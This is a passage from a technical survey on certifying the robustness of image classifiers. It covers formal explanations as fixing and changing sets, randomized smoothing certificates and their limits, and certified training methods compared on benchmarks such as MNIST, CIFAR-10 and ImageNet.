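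The experiments used networks with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 30 and 10 units, and tested each network on the 100 images on which it was least confident. After an hour, the upper bound was on average 1.61 times the lower bound for MNIST and 1.19 times for Fashion MNIST. With neighbouring pixels grouped into single features, every run finished within an hour, but the fixing sets contained more pixels.

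Izza and Marques-Silva describe the reverse method, which finds the smallest changing set from a partial list of fixing sets. It takes a smallest hitting set of the list and uses the verifier to check whether changing those features can alter the label. If so, the hitting set is a smallest changing set. If not, the remaining features contain a new minimal fixing set, which the method adds to the list.

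Suppose the list for this rule contains only {1, 3} and the method tries {3}. Changing x₃ alone does not alter the label, so the method adds {1, 2} to the list. The smallest hitting set is now {1}, and changing x₁ does alter the label. Every failed attempt also gives a lower bound on the size of a changing set, because none can be smaller than the hitting set just tried.

### Widening fixed values to intervals

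A fixing set guarantees the label only when the features in it keep their exact values. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) replace each fixed value with a range that is as wide as possible. If the ranges are intervals, the result is a certified box.

At the centre of the two-unit network, with the whole domain allowed, the only minimal fixing set is {1}. It certifies the vertical line x₁ = 0, which has no area. Widening the range of x₁ to −1 ≤ x₁ < 0.5 turns this line into the largest certified box from the previous section.

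The paper's example is a formula for a student's grade. The final score is the larger of the project mark and a weighted average of the quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) marks. A score from 7 up to but not including 9 earns a B. A student with 5 on the quiz, 10 on the exam, 5 on the homework and 8 on the project gets a B. Raising either the quiz or the project mark to 10 would give an A, so each is a changing set by itself and every fixing set must contain both. The two marks together form a fixing set. The algorithm then widens each range in steps of 0.2 until the grade could change, and finds that any quiz mark from 0 to 6.6 and any project mark from 7 to 8.8 guarantee a B, whatever the exam and homework marks.

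Each step needs another call to the oracle, and widening one feature first can leave less room to widen the next. Ensembles of decision trees don't need an arbitrary step size, because they compare each feature with finitely many thresholds. Izza and colleagues tested random forests of 100 trees on 38 datasets and widened ranges on 35 of them. Computing the widened explanations took 7.11 seconds on average, with dataset averages between 0.02 and 144 seconds.

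The duality also holds for these ranges. Every adversarial example has a value outside the certified range for at least one feature in the fixing set, because otherwise the guarantee would apply to it.

### Network sizes and running times

Before distance-restricted explanations, methods of this kind could handle networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva used the verifier Marabou on 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. These networks have only five inputs, so each explanation took five calls to Marabou.

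Images need far more calls. Izza and Marques-Silva run up to 30 calls at once to find a minimal changing set. On their largest MNIST network, with a max-norm radius of 0.15, this took about 16 minutes per image, while a binary search without parallel calls never finished within four hours. The changing sets contained 572 of the 784 pixels on average.

Boumazouza and colleagues compared their method with VeriX+, an earlier method that uses Marabou to test groups of pixels. The table shows the average size of the fixing sets and the time per image, at radius 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs. The last column shows the results after a final run of VeriX+ to make the sets minimal.

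| Network | VeriX+ | Relaxation only | Relaxation, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

VeriX+ returns minimal sets, but on three of the four networks they are larger than the sets from the relaxation, which need not be minimal. Here, the choice of which features to release affected set size more than the looseness of the bounds did. Boumazouza and colleagues also computed fixing sets for a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, but they note that the relaxation's error grows with depth.

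The largest network De Palma and colleagues tested was an MNIST network with roughly 230,000 ReLUs. For one digit at radius 0.25, the standard fixing set covered a large part of the image because many verifier calls timed out. The pixels for which a counterexample was found covered only a small part, and they corresponded to a recognisable change in the digit's shape.

### Hard calls and long lists

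Both lists can be hard to compute, even though the duality between them is exact. Each call to the oracle checks whether the classifier is robust to changes in the free features, which is as hard in the worst case as exact verification. Getting from one list to the other is also hard, because finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can often find one in practice, and that this is often faster than searching for the smallest fixing set directly.

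The lists can also differ greatly in length. Take 20 pairs of inputs between 0 and 1, with every input nominally 1. Let the nominal score be 0.5 and the rival score be the sum of ReLU(1 − x − y) over the pairs (x, y). Setting both inputs of any pair to 0 changes the label, but if at least one input in every pair stays at 1, the rival score is 0 and the label stays the same. The minimal changing sets are therefore the 20 pairs. A minimal fixing set takes one input from each pair, so this network with 20 hidden units has 2²⁰ minimal fixing sets, more than a million.

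*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that all the minimal changing sets of a decision tree with binary features can be listed in polynomial time. Each path to another label gives one candidate set, the features whose nominal values conflict with that path, and the minimal candidates are the minimal changing sets. No comparably fast method exists for listing all the fixing sets.

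## Certified regions of randomly smoothed classifiers

Most of the certificates described so far use a network's weights, and they become loose or slow to compute as networks grow. Randomised smoothing needs only the labels a classifier returns, so it works for networks of any size or design. However, it certifies a new classifier built from the original, and the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

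### A majority vote over noisy inputs

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. Given an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ (the noise level) to every coordinate and returns the label that f gives most often. Let p(x) be the probability that f gives the nominal label to a noisy copy of x. With two labels, g returns the nominal label wherever p(x) is above ½.

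Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its label at every input within ℓ2 distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the nominal input x₀, where p = p(x₀). Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The radius grows with the noise level and with the base classifier's consistency under noise.

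For example, suppose the input is a single number, the noise level is 1, and f gives the nominal label exactly on the interval from −1.645 to 1.645. A noisy copy of the nominal input 0 lands in this interval with probability 0.9, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28.

This radius applies to g, not f. If we change f to give another label to points between 0.1 and 0.101, the robustness radius of f at 0 falls from 1.645 to 0.1. But p falls by only about 0.0004, and the certified radius of g is still 1.28.

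### The worst base classifier is a half-space

To prove the formula, suppose that an attacker moves the input by δ. We know that f gives the nominal label with probability p around x₀, and we want the smallest probability it could have around x₀ + δ. Let q₀ and q_δ be the probability densities of the noisy inputs around these two points, and let f(z) be 1 where f gives the nominal label and 0 elsewhere. If we also allow values in between, the problem is

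minimise ∫ f(z) q_δ(z) dz
subject to ∫ f(z) q₀(z) dz = p and 0 ≤ f(z) ≤ 1 for every z.

Both integrals are linear in f, so this is a linear program with one variable for every point in the input space. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive the certificate from its dual. With a multiplier λ ≥ 0 for the constraint on p, the Lagrangian is

λp + ∫ f(z) (q_δ(z) − λq₀(z)) dz.

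Nothing now connects the values of f at different points, so the minimum has f(z) = 1 where the bracket is negative and f(z) = 0 elsewhere. This gives the lower bound

λp − ∫ max(λq₀(z) − q_δ(z), 0) dz,

which is valid for every λ ≥ 0 by weak duality.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the densities is

q_δ(z)/q₀(z) = exp((δ·(z − x₀) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²).

It depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, so the minimising f gives the nominal label on a half-space. We can choose λ so that this half-space has probability exactly p around x₀. It then satisfies the original constraint, so the two problems have the same value and strong duality holds. The edge of the half-space lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x₀. After a move of length ‖δ‖ towards it, the probability of the nominal label is

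Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which is above ½ exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

Cohen and colleagues reached the same result through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about the best test for telling two distributions apart. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats the problem as a fractional knapsack. Each point z contributes q₀(z) to the required probability and adds q_δ(z) to the total being minimized, so taking the points with the lowest ratio q_δ(z)/q₀(z) first gives the minimum. The paper extends this formulation to inputs that mix different kinds of data.

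Strong duality failed for ReLU networks because the average of two allowed points might not be allowed. For smoothed classifiers, the allowed points are functions with values between 0 and 1, and the average of two such functions is also allowed. The attacker's choice of δ could still cause a duality gap, so Zhang and colleagues require that a single δ be the worst choice for every λ. Gaussian noise has the same shape in every direction, so any δ of the maximum length satisfies this condition.

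### Why a gap remains

The certificate is exact when the base classifier is a half-space. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier doesn't change its labels, and that the certified radius equals the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights.

For other base classifiers, solving the linear program exactly still leaves a gap. In the one-dimensional example, the probability of the nominal label at x is

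p(x) = Φ(1.645 − x) − Φ(−1.645 − x),

which falls to ½ at x ≈ 1.64. The true radius of g is therefore about 1.64, or 0.36 more than the certified radius. But a base classifier that gives the nominal label to every number below 1.28 also has p = 0.9 at the nominal input, and its smoothed version changes label at 1.28. A method that knows only p cannot tell the two apart, so it has to certify the smaller radius.

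Zhang and colleagues describe the certificate as a minimum over a class of functions that contains the base classifier. If the class contained only the base classifier, the bound would be exact but impractical to compute. Allowing every function with the same p as the base classifier makes the problem easy, but the class then includes classifiers that are less robust than the base classifier.

The gap between the certified radius and the true robust radius can be infinite. Following a construction by Cohen and colleagues, let f give the nominal label everywhere except between −0.613 and 0.613. At 0, the probability of the nominal label is 0.54, which certifies a radius of 0.1. Moving away from 0 makes noisy copies less likely to land in that interval, so g gives the nominal label to every input.

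With more than two labels, common practice widens the gap further. If the top label has probability p_A and every other label has probability at most p_B, the certified radius is

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For σ = 1, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.77. But Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) note in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that implementations usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, as if one other class received all the remaining probability. This reduces the radius to 0.25.

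### More information about the base classifier

The slope of p(x) at the nominal input distinguishes the interval from the half-space. It is zero for the interval, because p(x) has its maximum at 0, but a half-space has the steepest slope possible for its value of p. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) derives the largest radius certifiable from p and the length of its gradient. If the gradient is zero, the worst base classifier gives the nominal label on a slab between two parallel planes, with equal probability on either side of the slab. In one dimension this slab is the interval in the example, so the certified radius rises from 1.28 to 1.64 and the gap disappears.

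The classifier with the excluded interval also has zero slope at 0, so the same formula raises its certified radius from 0.1 to about 0.43. Its true radius is infinite, but the formula cannot certify more because a slab with the same p and slope has exactly that radius.

Levine and colleagues found that the improvement is small for most inputs. On a two-dimensional test problem with 100 million noise samples per point, the radii grew noticeably only for points near the centre of a class surrounded by the other class. The gradient is also hard to estimate for images because the number of samples their method needs grows in proportion to the input dimension.

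*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) uses the direction of the gradient as well as its length. The certified region then extends farthest in the direction that increases p, so it is no longer a ball. The paper reports large improvements in ℓ1 radii and for attacks on a single colour channel, but only small ones in general ℓ2 radii.

A Gaussian-smoothed probability p(x) provably equals its Taylor series everywhere, so all its derivatives at one input determine its value at every other input, and therefore the exact region where it exceeds ½. In principle, this closes the gap between the inner and outer bounds completely, but each derivative has to be estimated from random samples.

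Other methods bound the change in p with a divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Yang and colleagues discuss a 2020 framework by Dvijotham, Hayes and others that covers the family of f-divergences. The version that uses only p can match the linear program in a limiting case, but its radii are too loose in practice for noise other than Gaussian. Another version uses many statistics of the base classifier and can certify larger radii, but it is about 100 times slower.

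### Other kinds of noise, and ellipsoids

Changing the noise changes both the certificate and the classifier. For ℓ1 perturbations, Yang and colleagues give exact formulas for several types of noise added independently to each coordinate. The table applies these formulas to noise with standard deviation 1. Laplace noise has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, while uniform noise is equally likely to take any value in an interval.

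| Noise | ℓ1 radius at p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.35 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Gaussian | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 0.16 | 1.14 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the base classifier is unsure and the smallest when it is nearly certain. This fits a theorem in the same paper, which shows that when p is just above ½, the best noise against ℓ1 attacks has a density that is constant on the surfaces of cubes, as uniform noise does. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 49% of images as correctly classified at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for Laplace noise.

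The benefit of non-Gaussian noise against ℓ2 attacks is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues observe that Gaussian noise in many dimensions almost always has a length close to σ√d, where d is the input dimension. They shift probability towards the centre, which raised the certified share of ImageNet images at radius 1 from 37% to 39%. Yang and colleagues tried several spherically symmetric distributions and found none that outperformed Gaussian noise.

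Gaussian noise can also have a different level σⱼ in each coordinate. Dividing every coordinate by its own σⱼ turns this into ordinary noise of level 1, so the same proof certifies every perturbation with

Σ (δⱼ/σⱼ)² < Φ⁻¹(p)².

This region is an ellipsoid with half-axes σⱼΦ⁻¹(p). Suppose the one-dimensional example has a second input that the base classifier ignores. Noise of level 3 on this input leaves p at 0.9 and certifies an ellipse with half-axes 1.28 and 3.84. Its area is three times that of the certified disc, but the ℓ2 radius is still 1.28.

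The noise levels must be the same for every input in the certified region. If we tune them separately for each image, the classifier uses different noise at a neighbouring input, and the proof no longer applies.

### The barrier for max-norm balls

In d dimensions, a max-norm ball of radius r has corners at ℓ2 distance r√d, so an ℓ2 certificate of radius R covers a max-norm radius of only R/√d. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers a max-norm radius of about 0.0026, which is less than the step between adjacent levels on the 256-level brightness scale.

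Three papers from early 2020 show that different noise cannot avoid this loss. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, consider noise that guarantees a max-norm radius ε for every base classifier whose top label leads by more than some fixed amount. Their argument has three steps:

1. Moving the noise by any vector in the max-norm ball must hardly change its distribution. Otherwise, some base classifier could detect the move and change its label.
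2. The noise must therefore spread widely compared with the length of each such vector. At least d/2 of the vectors are at right angles to one another and have length ε√d.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the expected squared length of the noise is at least proportional to d × ε²d, so the average variance per pixel is at least proportional to ε²d.

For an ImageNet picture, a radius of 8/255 and a required lead of ½, the bound requires noise with a root mean square of at least 0.61 per pixel value, where the full brightness range is 1. Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 18. The constant in the bound is therefore far from tight, but both figures grow with √d, where d is the number of pixel values.

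*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates. Yang and colleagues' result also covers noise that varies between inputs. They require only that smoothing keeps distant inputs distinguishable, and prove that max-norm radii certified from p alone must shrink at least as fast as 1/√d.

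These results limit what can be proved from p alone, and a particular smoothed classifier may be much more robust than its certificate shows. If the base classifier is a half-space that depends on a single pixel, the true max-norm radius of the smoothed classifier is σΦ⁻¹(p), which is √d times the certified radius. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that this limit doesn't apply to certificates that use higher derivatives.

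The barrier also matters less if large images can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that they can, because a classifier can average over neighbouring pixels. If we enlarge an image by replacing each pixel with a k by k block, averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of k. The noise level can then grow by k, the same factor as √d, so the max-norm radius stays the same. But real high-resolution images are not just enlarged small ones. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues certified 32% of images at a max-norm radius of 8/255, but on ImageNet they got no useful max-norm results.

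### Sampling error and the chance of a false certificate

For a neural network we can't calculate p exactly, so we have to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the likely answer.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
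4. If the bound is above ½, use it in place of p in the formula for the radius. Otherwise, return no answer.

Sampling makes the certified radius smaller, but this loss is separate from the gap in the linear program. The table shows both for the one-dimensional example, assuming that exactly 90% of the samples get the nominal label.

| Quantity | Radius |
|---|---|
| True radius of the smoothed classifier | 1.64 |
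| Certificate if p is known exactly | 1.28 |
| Certificate from 100,000 samples | 1.26 |
| Certificate from 1,000 samples | 1.11 |

More samples can bring the certificate arbitrarily close to 1.28 but not beyond it. The number of samples matters more when the base classifier is nearly certain. Even if all samples agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ with 100,000 samples and about 2.5σ with 1,000.

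The 0.1% failure probability applies to each input, so a test set of 10,000 images could contain up to ten false certificates on average. Because of the gap in the linear program, many overestimates of p do not produce a false certificate. In the example, a false certificate would need a lower bound on p above 0.95, which is practically impossible with 100,000 samples when p is 0.9. But if the base classifier is a half-space, any overestimate of p gives a false certificate.

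Outer bounds also become statistical. For an ordinary network, one evaluation confirms an adversarial example, but for a smoothed classifier we must show that p(x) is below ½, which takes more samples the closer the example is to the boundary. In the example, the input 1.7 has p(x) ≈ 0.478, and about 5,000 samples are enough to establish that it is below ½ with 99.9% confidence in a typical run. At 1.65, p(x) is 0.4975, and almost 400,000 samples are needed.

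An attacker can exploit this uncertainty even inside the certified ball. The ordinary prediction procedure uses fewer samples and returns no answer if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could move an input to a point where p(x) is barely above ½, so that the procedure often returns no answer even though the smoothed classifier's label is unchanged.

### Cheaper certificates with weaker guarantees

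In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single GPU. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 pictures. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists this computing time as a main limitation, along with the need to train the base classifier on noisy inputs.

*RRISE* trains a second network to predict how often the base classifier would return each label under noise. It then uses held-out examples to turn these predictions into radii that are correct with high probability.

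Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, introduced ProxC, which replaces the certificate with a single noisy evaluation. ProxC approves an input if the base classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that the certificate rejects can be falsely approved, so they choose the lowest threshold that approves few enough of them.

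The guarantee is that, on average over future inputs, at most 5% of cases are false approvals, in which an attack has changed the label but the method still approves the input. The attacker may also try to raise the chance of approval, so the threshold must meet a stricter limit on clean images. For an attack of ℓ2 size r, the smoothing formula gives this limit as Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ). The table shows the limit for σ = 0.5 and the share of ImageNet images that each method accepts for a ResNet-50 network.

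| ℓ2 radius | Limit on clean images | Smoothing certificate | ProxC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 70.1% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 64.9% | 46.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 54.7% | 29.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | 45.5% | – |

No threshold can work at radius 0.75, because the calculation always adds one hypothetical failure to the calibration set. With 500 images, that failure alone makes the failure rate 0.2%, which is already too high for this radius. A variant that takes 20,000 noise samples for each calibration image can reach this radius, at least for a vision transformer.

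At radius 0.14, the smoothing certificate takes 2,000 evaluations of the network per image, while ProxC takes 51, of which 50 determine the label. In another mode, ProxC runs the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects an image. This mode accepts 72.4% of images and takes 829 evaluations per image on average.

An approval from ProxC does not give an inner bound on the input's robust region. The guarantee allows false approvals on up to 5% of all inputs, so if the method approves 56% of them, as many as one approval in eleven could be false. An approved ball can therefore contain an adversarial example, which a sound certificate would rule out. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes, and that the guarantee depends on future clean inputs resembling the calibration images. They suggest the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors,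 such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

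## How training narrows the gap and what it costs

Randomised smoothing makes a classifier easier to certify by changing how it predicts. Certified training keeps the ordinary prediction and adjusts the weights to make certificates that take little compute tight. Certified training usually shrinks the gap between the two bounds a great deal, but it also lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

### From single inputs to a test set

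Researchers compare trained networks on a whole test set at a fixed radius. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the ball. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a verifier proves this. Accuracy under attack counts every correctly classified image for which an attack finds no adversarial example. Therefore

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack,

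and the difference between the two outer figures is the share of images that remain undecided.

*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) states the same interval and points out that certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. A proof from any sound verifier counts, so adding a verifier can't lower certified accuracy and may raise it. On one MNIST network, a linear relaxation certified 14% of the images and a semidefinite relaxation certified 22%. Running the semidefinite method only on images the linear one had failed to certify brought the total to 36%, when at most 48% could be robust, and cut the time from 156 minutes to 72. The semidefinite method should have been tighter, but its solver often failed to converge.

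### Training on a certificate

Ordinary training minimises a loss that falls as the margin of the correct label rises. With two labels and margin m, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For robustness we would like to minimise the largest loss in the ball, but finding it is as hard as the attack problem. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at an adversarial example found by PGD, which is at most the largest loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the largest loss, computed by putting a certificate's lower bound on the margin into the same formula.

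In the two-unit network at radius 0.5, the smallest margin is 0.5 and the interval bound is −0.5. The largest loss is therefore 0.47, and the interval loss is 0.97.

Training can lower the interval loss by making the network more robust or by making the interval bound tighter. Multiplying x₂ by a weight t shows the second effect alone. The units then compute ReLU(x₁ + t·x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − t·x₂). For any t between 0 and 1, the smallest margin is still 1.5 − 2ε, but the interval bound is 1.5 − 2(1 + t)ε.

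| Weight t | Robustness radius | Radius certified by intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Around this input, adversarial training doesn't push t in either direction, because the smallest margin doesn't depend on it. Interval training pushes t towards 0, where the gap disappears but the network's output no longer depends on x₂. At the input (0.6, 1), the rival's score then falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and the label changes. If the rival label was the correct one, the network now misclassifies an unaltered input.

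For Salman and colleagues' network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the best relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24% on the robust error at radius 0.1, close to the exact value of 14.45%.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained one seven-layer convolutional design with many methods and carefully tuned each one. With interval training for CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 2/255, certified accuracy was 55.99% and accuracy under attack was 56.10%, so only about one image in a thousand remained undecided. With adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 72.41% and certified accuracy was about 0%. The zero is based on only the first ten images, none of which the verifier certified within 1,000 seconds each. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still certify none of ten random ones about 6% of the time.

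The number of unstable units explains much of the difference. Mao and colleagues estimated it by feeding 50 noisy copies of each image through the network and counting the units that switched. On MNIST at radius 0.1, interval training left about a third as many unstable units as a strong form of adversarial training. Having fewer unstable units narrows the gap from both sides, because the verifier has fewer branches to check and the network has fewer linear pieces, so an attack can more easily find the smallest margin.

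### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with the loosest relaxation often gives the best network, even though a tighter one should do better if the training loss contains the relaxation's error. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations and certified the resulting networks at a max-norm radius of 0.3. They measured tightness separately, on a normally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

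| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Intervals at unstable units only (hBox) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with interval limits on hidden units | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's parallel lines | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is at least as tight as another on every network, training with the tighter one would certify at least as many images, given a perfect optimiser. The weights that are best for the looser relaxation certify at least as many images under the tighter one, and the tighter one's own best weights do at least as well as those. The hBox relaxation is provably tighter than intervals, yet training with it gave a result 3.1 points lower, so the optimiser must have been less successful at finding good weights.

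They propose two reasons. One is that some relaxations make the loss jump. For example, CROWN sets the slope of an unstable unit's lower line to either 0 or 1. Suppose we add a small constant b to the inputs of both units in the two-unit network and compute CROWN's lower limit for a₁ + a₂ at radius 0.3. The limit is about −0.6 when b is slightly positive, because the slopes are 1, and 0 when b is slightly negative, because the slopes are 0. Gradient descent can't anticipate this jump, because the gradient describes only one side of it. CROWN with interval limits and hBox have jumps too.

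The other reason is sensitivity. Wong and Kolter's slope, u/(u − l), has no jumps, but u and l depend on the weights of all the earlier layers, so the loss can curve sharply as the weights change, and a gradient step can overshoot. Interval bounds avoid both the jumps and the sensitivity. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the tighter relaxations to remove one flaw, they often made another property worse.

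De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found exceptions to the paradox: tighter relaxations trained better networks for ℓ2 balls, and also for small max-norm balls on CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results fit this. Using CROWN for the last step of the bound raised certified accuracy from 55.99% to 57.11% at radius 2/255, but lowered it from 35.28% to 32.59% at 8/255.

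### Mixing attacks with intervals

Interval training heavily restricts the weights, as the example with t suggests. Mao and colleagues measured how close each network's interval bounds were to the best possible ones. At small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, but a good verifier still certified them. There was no such clear pattern at large radii.

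The best recent methods therefore use intervals sparingly. Their losses are no longer valid bounds on the largest loss in the ball, but this doesn't affect the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network. Three of them work as follows:

- MTL-IBP adds the two losses in fixed proportions, (1 − τ) × attack loss + τ × interval loss.
- SABR runs an attack and then computes interval bounds on a small box near the adversarial input.
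- TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that an error in one direction partly cancels an error in the other.

For the two-unit network at radius 0.5, an attack reaches the point (0.5, 0). A box of half-width 0.1 centred at (0.4, 0) contains this point and stays inside the ball. Intervals give a lower bound of 0.3 on the margin over that box, which is much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than their bound of −0.5 over the whole ball.

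Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, change the attack part of the loss in a method they call AD-CERT. They first train a teacher network on adversarial examples. They then train a student with the same architecture to give each attacked image the label probabilities that the teacher gives the original image. The student's loss also includes an interval loss, as before.

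The teacher's probabilities replace the single correct label. With a single label, the attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest when the margin between them is ln 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that using the teacher's probabilities makes the loss smoother.

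The table shows percentages for CIFAR-10. EDAC is the stronger form of adversarial training mentioned above. The AD-CERT figures come from Melis and colleagues, who used a different verifier. The rest come from Mao and colleagues.

| Training | Unaltered images, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Under attack, 2/255 | Unaltered images, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Under attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
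| PGD examples | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |
| Intervals | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |

A small gap is not a good goal in itself. At radius 2/255, AD-CERT leaves 3.3% of the images undecided and interval training only 0.1%, yet AD-CERT certifies nine percentage points more. But if the interval part of AD-CERT's loss is too weak, certified accuracy collapses. In tests on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, reducing that part at first raised certified accuracy and the accuracies on unaltered and attacked images. Beyond a certain point, only the last two kept rising.

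On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT reaches 98.85% accuracy on unaltered images, 93.98% certified accuracy and 94.64% accuracy under attack. On TinyImageNet at radius 1/255, the corresponding figures are 40.06%, 28.19% and 31.14%.

The recent gains are small. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AD-CERT is 0.32 points ahead of the next best ReLU method, CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. In a second comparison by Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT scored 0.24 points lower at that radius than it did in the first. Careful tuning matters about as much as the choice of method. On MNIST at radius 0.3, better tuning raised plain interval training from 93.10% to 93.80%, within 0.2 points of the best result.

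### Networks built with a small Lipschitz constant

A network with a known Lipschitz constant comes with a certificate, but the certified radius can be close to zero unless the training loss encourages a large margin. Certifying an ℓ2 radius ε with Lipschitz constant L requires a margin of at least √2·L·ε, and Brau and colleagues describe a loss that penalises every image whose margin is smaller. A large margin alone does not guarantee that the decision boundary is far away. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, an ordinary residual network has a margin of 10.2 on an image that is only about 0.07 from the boundary. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

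As of 2026, the largest networks of this kind are the LipNeXt models of Hu and colleagues. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as percentages, with and without extra training images from a generative model.

| Parameters | Generated images | Unaltered images | Certified, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
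| 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without the extra images, the larger network overfits and certifies fewer images at the two larger radii. More data helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

On ImageNet, the largest model trained for radius 36/255 correctly classifies 57.0% of unaltered images. The version trained for radius 1 correctly classifies 41.0%, so training for the larger radius lowers this accuracy by 16 percentage points.

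These figures use ℓ2 balls, so they can't be compared directly with the max-norm figures above, but a rough conversion is possible. The corners of a max-norm ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image are at an ℓ2 distance of about 111/255 from the image, so the best LipNeXt model certifies slightly less than 55.8% of images on that max-norm ball, although it was not trained for the max norm. AD-CERT certifies 65.08%.

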